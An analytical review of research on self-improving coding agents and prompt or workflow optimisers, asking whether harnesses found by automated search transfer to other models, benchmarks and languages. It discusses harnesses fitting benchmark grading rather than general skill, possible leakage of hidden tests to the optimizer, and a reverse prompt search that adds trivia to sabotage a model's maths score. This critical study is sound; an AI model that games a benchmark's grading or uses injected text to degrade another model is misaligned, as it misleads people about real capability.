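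The Polyglot agent's poor result on SWE-bench may come from the change of model alone, since the agent had already lost almost all of its advantage when Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran it on Polyglot itself. It is also possible that a search on SWE-bench finds more useful changes than a search on Polyglot, because SWE-bench tasks demand more of the tools an agent uses to find its way around a large project. Running the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench with o3-mini would help to separate the two explanations, as would running the SWE-bench agent on Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

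Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements "reflect general skill acquisition rather than overfitting or exploitation of benchmark-specific artifacts". The SWE-bench agent's result on Polyglot is good evidence for this and arguably the paper's best transfer result, because the model, the source of the tasks and most of the programming languages all changed at once. The reverse test adds little further evidence.

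Both conclusions rest on one agent per benchmark. Three separate Polyglot searches averaged 40.7% on the tasks used for scoring, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result on Polyglot itself is fairly reproducible. But the three agents may have reached similar scores through different changes, some of which transfer better than others.

### How much did the seed harness hold the models back?

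Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of 40.5 points is the largest in the paper. But it scored 19.0% with the seed harness, one point lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer and stronger model should have scored higher, unless the harness was limiting its performance.

Anthropic published a standard score of 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and a higher one of 70.3%, which appears in its *The best AI for developers*. According to Data Phoenix, Anthropic tested the model on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a shell and a file-editing tool. The discovered harness reached 59.5% on its 200 tasks. The task sets differ, so the gap of about three points between 59.5% and 62.3% means little. Still, the discovered harness shows no advantage over the one Anthropic's engineers wrote by hand, and most of its 40.5-point gain seems to come from removing a handicap in the starting harness.

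The same is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search. Anthropic had built a harness for it with a short prompt, a shell and an editor, and reported 49% on all 500 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that, with this model, the open-source coding agent OpenHands solved 51.0% of their 200 tasks and their own agent solved 50.0%. The search started from a much weaker harness and caught up with what engineers had already made, which is impressive for an automated method, but it did not find a design that gave the model abilities it lacked in existing harnesses.

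The new editor also resembles Anthropic's in its details. Anthropic had tried several ways of letting a model change a file and found string replacement the most reliable. The model supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once. The editor produced by the search follows the same rule and uses the same names as Anthropic's published editor: a `str_replace` command with parameters `old_str` and `new_str`, and a `view_range` option in which −1 stands for the end of the file.

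This is probably not a coincidence. Anthropic released that editor in October 2024 together with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the changes in the search. The documentation describes the tool's format as "built into Claude's model", and the version for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has identical capabilities. The seed's shell tool also has the same kinds of instructions as Anthropic's, covering how to escape text, the lack of internet access and how to run commands in the background. The seed looks like Anthropic's harness with a cruder editor, and the search in effect restored the missing editor features.

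If so, the transfer to Claude 3.7 Sonnet has two possible explanations. Editing part of a file could be useful to any model that works on large projects, or Claude models could be especially good with this editor because they already know its format. The smaller gain with o3-mini, which comes from another company, fits the second explanation, but o3-mini may also have been unable to solve many more of the tasks with any editor. Zhang and colleagues note that the value of a new tool depends heavily on how the model was trained.

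Besides the new editor, the changes included extra attempts and a judge, which also raise scores but use more computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents generally cost more to run than the seed, though cost and performance do not always rise together. Their ablations remove parts of the search, such as the archive, rather than parts of the discovered harness, so it is unclear how many points come from the editor and how many from repeated attempts. Adding only Anthropic's editor to the seed and running it with all three models would largely answer this.

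### Did the search find general designs or follow instructions?

The changes may have transferred partly because o1 was prompted to suggest general ones. Its instructions say that "tools should be designed to be as general as possible" and should work in any GitHub repository. They also rule out hard-coding details of a particular project and require an improvement that is not specific to the task in the log. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find a reusable design when the prompt includes that requirement, but it does not show that selection by benchmark score favours such designs, since every candidate was produced under these instructions.

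The same prompt could also have led to overfitting, because it showed o1 the hidden tests used to grade solutions to each failed SWE-bench task, along with their results. The agent never saw these tests while solving tasks, but o1 could in principle have passed on hints that ended up in the harness. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised tests. They also cite the transfer results as evidence that the improvements are general.

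The tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini can't show whether the harness contained hints about the benchmark tasks, because they used the same 200 SWE-bench tasks as the search, and any hints would have helped the new models too. The Polyglot test is much more informative, because hints about Django's hidden tests would be useless for exercises in Rust or Java. The 14.7-point gain there makes it very unlikely that memorised answers explain most of the SWE-bench agent's improvement.

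A harness can also fit a benchmark in less obvious ways. One of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent made the harness check each solution before accepting it. If the solution is empty or changes only test files, the harness restores the original code and tries again, up to three attempts in total. The check makes sense on SWE-bench, where a solution has to repair the program itself. But if a user asked the agent to write missing tests for a project, the check would reject a correct answer. The rule would transfer to any benchmark that rewards the same kind of work, so testing on those benchmarks would not expose the problem.

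### The Huxley-Gödel Machine's transfer test

A later system starts from the same code as the Darwin Gödel Machine but uses a different rule to choose which agents to modify. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that score well themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so its method favours agents whose descendants have scored well.

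They first reran the Darwin Gödel Machine's method with newer models, using GPT-5 to write the changes and the smaller GPT-5 mini to run the candidates. The starting agent, almost unchanged from the original, already solved 40.0% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's method raised this to 53.3%, and the new method raised it to 56.7%. These gains are very uncertain with only 60 tasks, but they are much smaller than the original 30 points. GPT-5 mini apparently used the crude editor better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had, which left less for the search to fix. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later self-improving agent that reached 78.3% on the same tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model with downloadable weights.

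For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues ran a larger search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, again with GPT-5 mini as the search model. This time they removed the seed agent's editor entirely, leaving it only a shell. The score on these tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 8.2 points. They then tested the discovered agent on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks. Since 93 of these also appear in SWE-bench Verified, they report separate results for the other 207.

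| Harness and base model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, GPT-5 mini | 34.8 | 44.0 |
| Discovered harness, GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| SWE-agent (hand-made), GPT-5 mini | 39.6 | 47.6 |
| Seed, GPT-5 | not reported | not reported |
| Discovered harness, GPT-5 | 48.8 | 57.3 |
| SWE-agent (hand-made), Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3 | 56.7 |

With GPT-5 mini, the gain on unseen tasks is 5.3 points, a retained share of 65%. The 95% interval is about −1 to 12 points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. This is also a mild test of transfer, close to testing on new tasks from the same benchmark, because both benchmarks consist of reported faults in Python projects, with the same format and kind of grading.

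The paper's main claim is about the run with GPT-5, which changed both the model and the benchmark. Wang and colleagues say that the agent's design principles "transfer robustly across backbone scales", where the backbone is the base model. But without a score for the seed agent with GPT-5, the transferred gain is unknown, and the rise from 40.1% to 48.8% may come entirely from the stronger model.

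The comparison with SWE-agent cannot fill this gap. The discovered harness with GPT-5 beats SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet by one task out of 207, but a stronger model could make up for a weaker harness. The comparison on GPT-5 mini is fairer because both harnesses use the same model. The discovered harness is ahead there too, by one unseen task. That supports the claim that the search matched a good hand-made design, at least on this benchmark.

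The harness may also not have been entirely new to GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote the changes in the smaller SWE-bench experiments, and if it also wrote them in the larger search, it was running its own code. The same complication arose when Hu and colleagues tested their ARC agents on GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent tasks that models are less likely to have seen in training. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, the agent solved 27.0% of the tasks in the benchmark's Lite version, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. This is evidence that the harness still works with a newer model on newer tasks. But as with GPT-5, they give no score for the seed agent, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to the search.

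## Do coding agents evolved on one programming language work in others?

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved its best SWE-bench agent only on Python projects, yet the agent gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, where most tasks are in other languages. This is plausible because much of a coding agent's work is the same in every language. It searches a project for a name, reads part of a file, replaces a few lines and tries again if a test fails.

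Checking the result depends much more on the language. A Python agent can usually run a test straight after an edit, but a C++ agent has to compile the project first, with a command that varies between projects. Languages also differ in their package managers, the names of their test files and the format of their error messages. A harness can contain hidden assumptions about any of these. For example, a syntax checker written for Python can't check Rust code, and a retry step that looks for Python's test summary may treat a successful Java run as a failure.

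### A search on Python tasks only

Zhang and colleagues tested this with another Darwin Gödel Machine run that used only Polyglot's Python tasks to guide the search. They then ran the resulting agent on the benchmark's C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust tasks. They compared it with the seed agent, with an agent evolved on all six languages, and with Aider, a hand-made coding agent whose developer also runs the Polyglot leaderboard.

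The Python-only agent did slightly better on Python than the agent evolved on all languages, and worse on the other five. Zhang and colleagues still call its results in those five comparable to the other agent's, and well above those of the seed and Aider. Their text doesn't give the scores, so it is hard to judge how much evolving the agent only on Python hurt its results in other languages. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, reports significant gains in Rust, C++ and Go in its blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, also without figures.

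The search used only Python tasks, but it may not have targeted Python alone. The published prompt for Polyglot searches lists all six languages as ones the agent has to handle. If the Python-only run used this prompt, the optimizer model was proposing changes for all six languages, and only the scoring was limited to Python.

Polyglot is also a fairly easy test of whether an agent transfers to other languages. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, its tasks come from Exercism, a website for learning to program, so an agent rarely has to deal with a large project's build system. The base model also stayed the same. If the search mostly fixed problems o3-mini had with the seed harness, as the weak results with Claude models suggest, those fixes would help o3-mini in every language.

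The comparison with Aider is slightly unfair because Aider's developer had been testing it under the standard leaderboard's rules, which let an agent that fails an exercise see the test results and try a second time. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and never showed the results.

*Evo²* (2026) later tested evolved harnesses on Polyglot with the model Qwen3.8-27B. A harness evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 72.4, and one evolved on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench scored 74.0. Harnesses evolved on different benchmarks can therefore do about equally well on Polyglot, but high scores alone do not show that the gains from evolution transferred.

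### The same search in eight languages

In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same search separately for eight languages and three base models, then examined what each harness contained. Their tasks came from Multi-SWE-bench, a collection of bugs reported in real projects, so the agents had to work with each language's build and test tools.

The seed harness had a two-sentence system prompt, basic task instructions and a shell. The search could change the prompts, add tools, store up to 12 short lessons in memory, or write hooks, which are code that sends the model a reminder at a particular moment. Each search had three rounds on the same 20 tasks. Before editing the harness, the model read the failed attempts and the grader's records of whether the code compiled and the tests ran. It also predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The next round checked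 the prediction, and the search dropped changes that lowered the score too much.

The same model did the tasks and wrote the edits. The table gives percentage success rates on held-out tasks for the seed harness, the hand-made mini-SWE-agent and the evolved harness, in that order.

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9 / 61.9 / 87.1 | 34.3 / 60.0 / 65.7 | 22.9 / 27.6 / 27.1 |
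| Java | 2.9 / 51.4 / 82.9 | 24.3 / 35.7 / 54.3 | 22.9 / 16.2 / 28.6 |
| C | 30.0 / 75.0 / 81.7 | 38.3 / 65.0 / 65.0 | 28.3 / 46.7 / 36.7 |
| JavaScript | 31.5 / 68.5 / 75.9 | 38.9 / 46.3 / 59.3 | 33.3 / 37.0 / 31.5 |
| TypeScript | 34.6 / 65.4 / 86.5 | 44.2 / 65.4 / 63.5 | 46.2 / 36.5 / 44.2 |
| Rust | 11.1 / 31.5 / 72.2 | 18.5 / 44.4 / 35.2 | 24.1 / 31.5 / 20.4 |
| Go | 13.0 / 25.9 / 37.0 | 18.5 / 27.8 / 33.3 | 22.2 / 27.8 / 22.2 |
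| Python | 75.0 / 72.6 / 73.2 | 73.2 / 71.4 / 66.1 | 67.9 / 65.5 / 67.9 |

In the seven languages other than Python, the evolved harness scored 24 to 80 points higher than the seed with Haiku and 15 to 31 points higher with DeepSeek. It did not improve on the seed in Python with any model, and with GPT-5-mini it showed no gain clearly beyond noise in any language. Its advantage over mini-SWE-agent is less consistent. With Haiku, it scored higher than mini-SWE-agent in all seven languages, but with DeepSeek it scored higher in four, tied in C, and scored lower in TypeScript and Rust.

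These scores are less precise than the paper's description suggests. It describes three attempts at each of 50 held-out tasks per language, or 150 attempts per score. But its records list 2,820 attempts for the 48 seed and evolved scores, and the percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 52 to 70 attempts. The paper's standard errors for the gains are 4 to 10 points, and each harness comes from a single search.

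### Where the gains came from

Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gains to fixing "recoverable execution defects". These are avoidable mistakes that ruin an attempt and that a simple rule can prevent. The three main ones are editing a test file, submitting code that does not compile, and submitting a fix without running the relevant test.

The search for C++ with Haiku shows how much one such rule can matter. In 16 of the seed's 18 failures, the model had added test cases to existing test files. These edits conflicted with the grader's own changes to the same files, so no tests ran and fixes that looked correct scored zero. A rule against editing test files, together with advice to keep changes small, raised the score on the search tasks from 10.0% to 62.5%. A hook that reminded the model to build the project and run the failing test raised it to 72.5%.

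Across all languages and models, the evolved harnesses solved 256 held-out tasks more often than the seed harness did. The seed's attempts edited a test file in 81% of these tasks and broke the test build in some other way in another 7%.

The most valuable rule was therefore largely about the benchmark's grading. Outside the benchmark, adding a test along with a fix is normally good practice and would rarely make a correct fix worthless. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains partly reflect what the harness learned about grading. The grading works the same way in every language, so a harness can transfer well between languages even when some of what it learned is useful only on this benchmark.

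The paper also argues that each language has its own typical defect. Code that does not compile makes up 70% of the detected defects in C++ but less than 10% in Go. These counts may exaggerate the difference, because an edited test file can itself break a C++ build, as happened in nearly all of Haiku's broken builds.

The same explanation fits the cases where the search didn't improve results. All three models rarely made the detected mistakes on Python tasks. GPT-5-mini rarely made them in any language, and mostly failed because it could not find the fault or write a correct fix. It beat Haiku in six of the seven languages other than Python with the seed harness, but Haiku was ahead in all seven with the evolved harnesses. Haiku was better at these programming tasks, but a few recurring mistakes had lowered its scores with the seed harness.

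GPT-5-mini also wrote its own edits, so it may have been a poor optimizer model. One experiment makes this less likely. Yang and colleagues repeated the search for DeepSeek on Go with three optimizer models, from the small GPT-OSS-20B to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The resulting harnesses scored between 33.3% and 35.6%, compared with 18.5% for the seed. The optimizer model's strength made little difference in this experiment, which covered only one language and one base model.

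### What the harnesses have in common

To compare the harnesses, Yang and colleagues split each one into individual rules. They labelled each rule with its general aim and any language-specific details, such as commands or file names. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of labels both harnesses shared by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap in aims was 0.55 for Haiku and 0.57 for DeepSeek, but the overlap in language-specific details was only 0.12 and 0.14.

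The C++ and Go harnesses for Haiku both include rules to leave test files alone, make small changes, start from the failing test and check that the code compiles. The C++ harness uses `make` and `ctest` for this check, while the Go harness uses `go build` and `go vet`. The Go harness also has a rule about comparing errors that makes sense only in Go. In each harness, between 18% and 40% of the rules contained a language-specific detail.

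The search seems better at rediscovering familiar good practice than at learning new facts about its environment. In one experiment, the researchers changed the environment so that running the failing test produced an error message that included the remedy. Three rounds should have been enough for the search to store that remedy as a lesson, but it wrote general advice about checking fixes instead, and the scores did not improve.

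### Moving a harness to another language

Yang and colleagues then ran each of DeepSeek's harnesses for C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript unchanged in the other four languages. Across the 20 combinations, the transferred harness's gain over the seed averaged 63% of the gain from the harness built for that language. The transferred harness beat the seed in 18 combinations but did worse than the purpose-built harness in 14.

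The C++ harness transferred best, averaging 95% of the gain from a harness built for the target language. In TypeScript it reached 150%, though this amounts to only about five more successes in 52 attempts. JavaScript was the hardest target, with harnesses from the other languages averaging 20%.

The worst result, −230%, came from using the JavaScript harness on TypeScript. Yang and colleagues explain that JavaScript needs no compilation, so this harness has no instruction to check that the code compiles. In C++ and Java, running a test compiles the project anyway. TypeScript's test tools often skip type checks, so the tests can pass on code the grader will reject.

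This explanation cannot account for the whole result, because the seed has no rule about compiling either and still solved 44.2% of the TypeScript attempts. The purpose-built harness solved 63.5%, so a share of −230% means that the JavaScript harness solved none. Either something in the JavaScript harness made every submission fail, perhaps an instruction about how to submit changes, or the experiment went wrong. Without this case, the average share rises to 79%.

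A second experiment removed the language-specific details. A model condensed the lessons from all the languages into ten general guidelines, and DeepSeek used these in each language. The guidelines produced 108% of the purpose-built harness's gain in Go and 113% in JavaScript, but 68% in Java, 65% in C++ and 48% in TypeScript. In JavaScript, they did far better than the transferred harnesses, which suggests that commands meant for another language can do harm.

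Yang and colleagues interpret the shortfall in Java, C++ and TypeScript as the part of the gain that depends on details of the language. But the general version lacked the hooks and longer prompts of the purpose-built harnesses, which may explain some of the shortfall. The guidelines also drew on lessons from the tested languages, so the results do not show how well the approach would work in a new language.

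### Languages that the search never used

*Harmony Harness* (2026) tested its harness on C and C++ after a search that used neither language. The search used BaxBench, a benchmark for writing secure web back ends in six other languages. The harness then ran on CWEval, where an agent writes a single function and the grader checks whether it works and whether it is secure. Scores rose by 13.9 points in C and 14.3 in C++. The improvement came from more secure code. Across CWEval's five languages, security rose by 15.5 points, while the share of functions that worked fell by 2.0.

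*VERSE* reports weaker results for searches on Python. It ran four existing search methods on Python tasks, then tested the resulting harnesses on 87 tasks in Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. They scored between 1.1 points below and 4.2 points above a blank harness. With VERSE's own tools and an optimizer that also improves itself, the harnesses scored 3.4 to 12.6 points above the blank one. VERSE's average improvement over the original methods was 10.3 points in both Go and Java, 4.9 in TypeScript and 2.3 in Rust. With only about 22 tasks per language, the differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

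The weak results of the original four methods fit Yang and colleagues' finding that Python tasks rarely expose the mistakes that matter in other languages. A search can't correct mistakes that its tasks don't expose. Python is still the usual choice for these searches, but C++ may be better if the harness has to work in several languages.

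## Do optimised prompts and workflows work with other models?

The harnesses that Yang and colleagues evolved for different languages shared many general aims but few commands. Harnesses evolved for different models might differ in the same way. The wording of instructions seems likely to transfer less well than the order of steps, because a search can tune wording to one model, while running tests before submitting code should help almost any model. Two kinds of search help to examine this. Prompt optimisation changes only a program's instructions to the model. Workflow search changes which calls the program makes to the model, and in what order.

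### An example of each kind of search

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) optimised the prompts of a program that answers questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one document. The program searches for documents, summarises what it finds, writes a second search query and searches again. The original prompt for the second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query.", which does not explain what the query is for. The optimised prompt is about a page long and explains that the second search should find documents the first one missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

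GEPA follows the usual search cycle but rewrites one prompt at a time. It tests each new version on a few tasks, then on a larger validation set only if the score improves. GEPA builds on any version that does best on at least one validation task, to avoid discarding a prompt with an unusual strength early.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for workflows instead. It writes each workflow as code and can insert ready-made steps, such as sampling several answers and choosing among them, running tests, or reviewing and revising a draft. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, the search started from a single model call with no instructions. Rounds 2 and 3 each added a ready-made step. Round 5 added a review step that changed answers without further reasoning. This lowered accuracy, so the best workflow was developed from a version without that step.

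In rounds 8 and 10 of the same search, AFlow improved the workflow by editing a prompt. Its workflows therefore contain optimised wording as well as a new order of steps, and it is hard to tell which of the two transfers.

### Prompts optimised on a smaller model

Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for six tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that both wrote the prompt changes and ran the candidate prompts. They then ran the finished prompts with GPT-4.1 Mini, and also optimised prompts directly for that model. The table gives gains over the original prompts in percentage points.

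| Task | Qwen3-8B (home gain) | Same prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini | Purpose-built prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 20.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 17.0 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
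| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 3.3 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 9.6 | 9.0 | 12.2 |

The retained share is 94%, and the transferred prompts achieved 74% of the gain from prompts built for GPT-4.1 Mini. On average, they also did better than prompts that MIPROv2, TextGrad and Trace had optimised directly on GPT-4.1 Mini, which gained 3.3 to 6.1 points. The choice of optimiser mattered more here than the choice of search model.

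About half of the total transferred gain comes from HotpotQA. With the original one-line prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 38.0% on it, below the 42.3% of the much smaller Qwen3-8B, so those prompts probably limited its score. Almost any clear explanation of the second query's purpose could have helped both models. Similarly, a crude editor limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests.

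On the two maths benchmarks, the transferred prompts achieved only 28% of the purpose-built gain. A maths problem already states what is wanted, so a prompt can add less about the task, and perhaps more of what it adds concerns how a particular model works. But the evidence is thin, because AIME-2025 has only 30 problems and a gain of 3.3 points means one more problem solved. The transferred prompts' apparent advantage over purpose-built prompts on HoVer is also within the noise.

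Other work with small models found similar results. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) evolved prompts with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, HoVer, PUPA and IFBench, and reported meaningful gains in most cases when Gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b ran them. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a bracket-matching task, these prompts raised the smaller Flash-Lite from 42.5% to 47.5% and the larger Pro from 72.5% to 80%. Flash itself reached 91%, so the prompts seem to have suited the model they were developed on better than the stronger Pro.

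### Prompts that brought no benefit to other models

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. The researchers also used GEPA, running a separate search for each of 11 models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families. The task was ANLI, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested every model with the prompts made for the other ten.

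On average, using a prompt optimised for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the baseline prompt, or about six of the 400 questions. This drop is too small to show that borrowed prompts generally do harm, but the result is far from the 9-point gain in Agrawal and colleagues' test. In most cases the borrowed prompt changed little, and the model gave the same answer as before to 90% of the questions. In one extreme case, the prompt for Llama 4 Maverick changed 46% of the answers of the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B.

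Chlenski and colleagues conclude that a prompt adapted to one model's failures does not generally fix another's. The task may matter as much, since deciding whether a statement follows from a passage needs far less explanation than writing the second query in a chain of searches. Their prompt searches were also short, with 20 steps on batches of 20 questions, so the prompts may not have contained much worth transferring.

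Shortening a prompt for one model can make it work less well with others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples while checking that a given model still produced acceptable answers, then ran the shortened prompts with five other models. The prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed with all five. This procedure removes text that one model doesn't need, even if other models do. Across the six models, prompts that kept more of the example tended to transfer better.

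Wording can also affect a model's score for reasons unrelated to the task. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions to the prompt that lower the score without contradicting the instructions. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of its answer. An ordinary search could just as easily find wording that prevents this mistake, but that wording would not help a model that never makes it.

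### Adapting a prompt to a new model

A developer can revise the old prompt for the new model instead of starting again. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) does this using tasks that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, since these are the most likely to show what the change of model broke. Fixing these failures can overwrite instructions the prompt still needs. To reduce that risk, *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) starts from the old prompt and uses the tasks that still succeed as evidence for keeping parts of it.

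On GPT-4.1 Mini, prompts optimised for the model scored 3.2 points higher on average than transferred ones, which roughly indicates how much adapting a transferred prompt could recover. The gap was widest on the two maths tasks, at 6.7 and 4.8 points. A full search also takes fairly few runs of the program. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA needed between about 1,800 and 7,100 per task, mostly for validation. For a prompt that many people use, a new search may be simpler than an adaptation method.

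### Workflows found with 2024 models

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues searched for one workflow with GPT-4o-mini and another with DeepSeek-V2.5, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the changes to each workflow. They then ran both workflows with four models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Base model | Single call | Best hand-made workflow | Found with GPT-4o-mini | Found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
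|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 91.6 | 94.7 (home) | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 (home) |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

Transferred workflows beat a single call in all six cases and the best hand-made workflow in five. When DeepSeek used the workflow built for GPT-4o-mini, its gain over a single call was 87% of the gain from the workflow built for DeepSeek. The figure was 49% when GPT-4o-mini used DeepSeek's workflow, and Zhang, Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that different models need different workflows.

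The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The test set has 131 problems, so the 3.9-point difference between the two workflows on GPT-4o-mini amounts to five problems. With one attempt per problem, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.5 to 8 points. The reported scores are averages over three runs, which narrows the interval only somewhat. GPT-4o failed only eight problems with a single call, so there was hardly any room for a workflow to help. Today's models leave even less room on problems this short, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

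In *AgentSwift*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the search to memory, tools and planning, and trained a small model to predict candidates' scores to avoid many test runs. With GPT-4o-mini, their best agent scored 80.6% on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, compared with 57.5% for the best hand-made agent. They report that agents found with GPT-4o-mini transferred well to other models. Like AFlow, AgentSwift can edit both prompts and structure, so it is unclear which accounts for an agent's success with a new model.

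### A direct comparison on twelve models

In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) compare prompt optimisers with a search over whole programs. In their method, also called MoMHa, Claude Code rewrites a Python program that can make several model calls, choose between prompts, check answers and retry. They ran the searches with Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested the resulting prompts and programs, unchanged, on 12 models, including Haiku. The tests covered ten domains, with 50 test tasks in each. Seven domains were kinds of skill, such as maths and database queries, and three were kinds of safety test.

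They rank the methods by a joint score:

J = 6 × accuracy × safety ÷ ln(tokens)

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and their number determines the cost. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm of that number, increasing it from 500 to 2,000 lowers the score by only about 18%. The safety tests pair a request with a user for whom it is dangerous, such as someone with hepatitis who wants to buy alcohol, and with a user for whom it is harmless. A harness earns credit for refusing in the first case and helping in the second. On text classification, MoMHa had an accuracy of 0.730 and a safety score of 0.781, and it used an average of 247 tokens, which gives a joint score of 0.62.

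MoMHa had the highest joint score on Haiku and on 7 of the 11 new models.

Much of this lead comes from safety. Mukherjee and Tanjim mainly compare MoMHa with MH, a search over whole programs that optimises only for accuracy. MoMHa raised safety by 37%, from 0.569 to 0.781, and average accuracy on the seven skills by 13%, from 0.478 to 0.539. It also used more tokens than MH on most of the skills. The safety difference is unsurprising, because MoMHa searched on the safety tasks while MH used a ready-made harness for them. This difference raises MoMHa's score relative to MH's in every domain, even database queries, because the formula multiplies each domain score by the method's single safety value.

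MoMHa was no more accurate than the prompt optimiser DSPy, which adds worked examples to the prompt; both scored 0.542. DSPy fell behind on the joint score partly because it used 2,229 tokens per task on the skills, compared with 672 for MoMHa. Mukherjee and Tanjim tried seven other ways of combining the three measures, and MoMHa still came first on these ten domains, so its advantage does not depend on the exact formula.

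The next table uses the published scores to compare how well each method's advantage held up when the model changed. It shows Haiku separately from the new models. The baseline is a plain chain-of-thought prompt, which involves no search.

| Method | What the search changes | Haiku 4.5 | Average of 11 new models | Lead over chain of thought, Haiku | Lead over chain of thought, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
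| Chain of thought | nothing | 0.371 | 0.275 | | |
| GEPA | prompts | 0.410 | 0.325 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| TextGrad | prompts | 0.440 | 0.357 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| DSPy | prompts | 0.344 | 0.388 | −0.027 | 0.113 |
| MoMHa | whole program | 0.570 | 0.422 | 0.199 | 0.147 |

MoMHa had the largest lead in both settings, but its lead with the new models was only 74% of its original lead, while the leads of all three prompt optimisers grew. Measured against MH instead, MoMHa kept 58% of its lead, GEPA 54% and TextGrad 67%. Neither calculation is evidence that whole programs transfer better than prompts.

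MoMHa lost to GEPA on GPT-5.4 and to DSPy on GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute the three losses to DSPy to these models' long hidden reasoning, which increases the token count. But token count cannot explain the result on o4-mini, where DSPy scored 0.324 and MoMHa 0.165. If both were equally accurate and safe, the logarithm of MoMHa's token count would have to be about twice DSPy's to produce that gap. MoMHa would then have used millions of tokens per task, but the harness has a limit of 100,000. MoMHa's harnesses must therefore have given worse answers on o4-mini.

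A likely cause is a limit on the length of replies. MoMHa's coding harness, for example, allows 512 tokens for its first call, and a reasoning model could use all of them before writing anything visible. Chain of thought's score also fell from 0.371 on Haiku to 0.117 on GPT-5-mini, so the limit may have affected most of the methods and determined the results of several of these comparisons.

### Is there a difference between wording and structure?

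MoMHa's results on coding and database queries are the best evidence that a program's structure can transfer. For hard programming problems, its harness prompts the model for a short analysis, then for the code. For database queries, it labels each column with its type and uses a second call to check complicated queries. Averaged over the 12 models, MoMHa's accuracy was 58.3% in coding and 36.8% in database queries, compared with 25.4% and 20.0% for MH. Its joint scores in these two domains were more than 60% above those of the best prompt optimiser, a gap too large for MoMHa's safety value to explain.

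Structure did not help everywhere, though. MoMHa was about 12 points less accurate than MH at multiple-choice questions and at finding names in text. The coding strategy did not carry over to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which wrote its answers in a different format. Many of the strategies came from notes the researchers supplied for each domain, so the search was partly choosing among ideas that people already expected to work widely.

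The evidence does not show that prompt wording generally transfers less well than workflow structure. The contrast between GEPA's success on HotpotQA and its failure on ANLI is larger than any consistent difference between prompts and workflows. A prompt that supplies missing information about the task can help many models, and a workflow can be useless to a model that runs out of tokens on the first step. To test the two parts separately, researchers would need to run the discovered workflow with its original plain prompts, and the optimised prompts in the original workflow, on both the search model and a new one.

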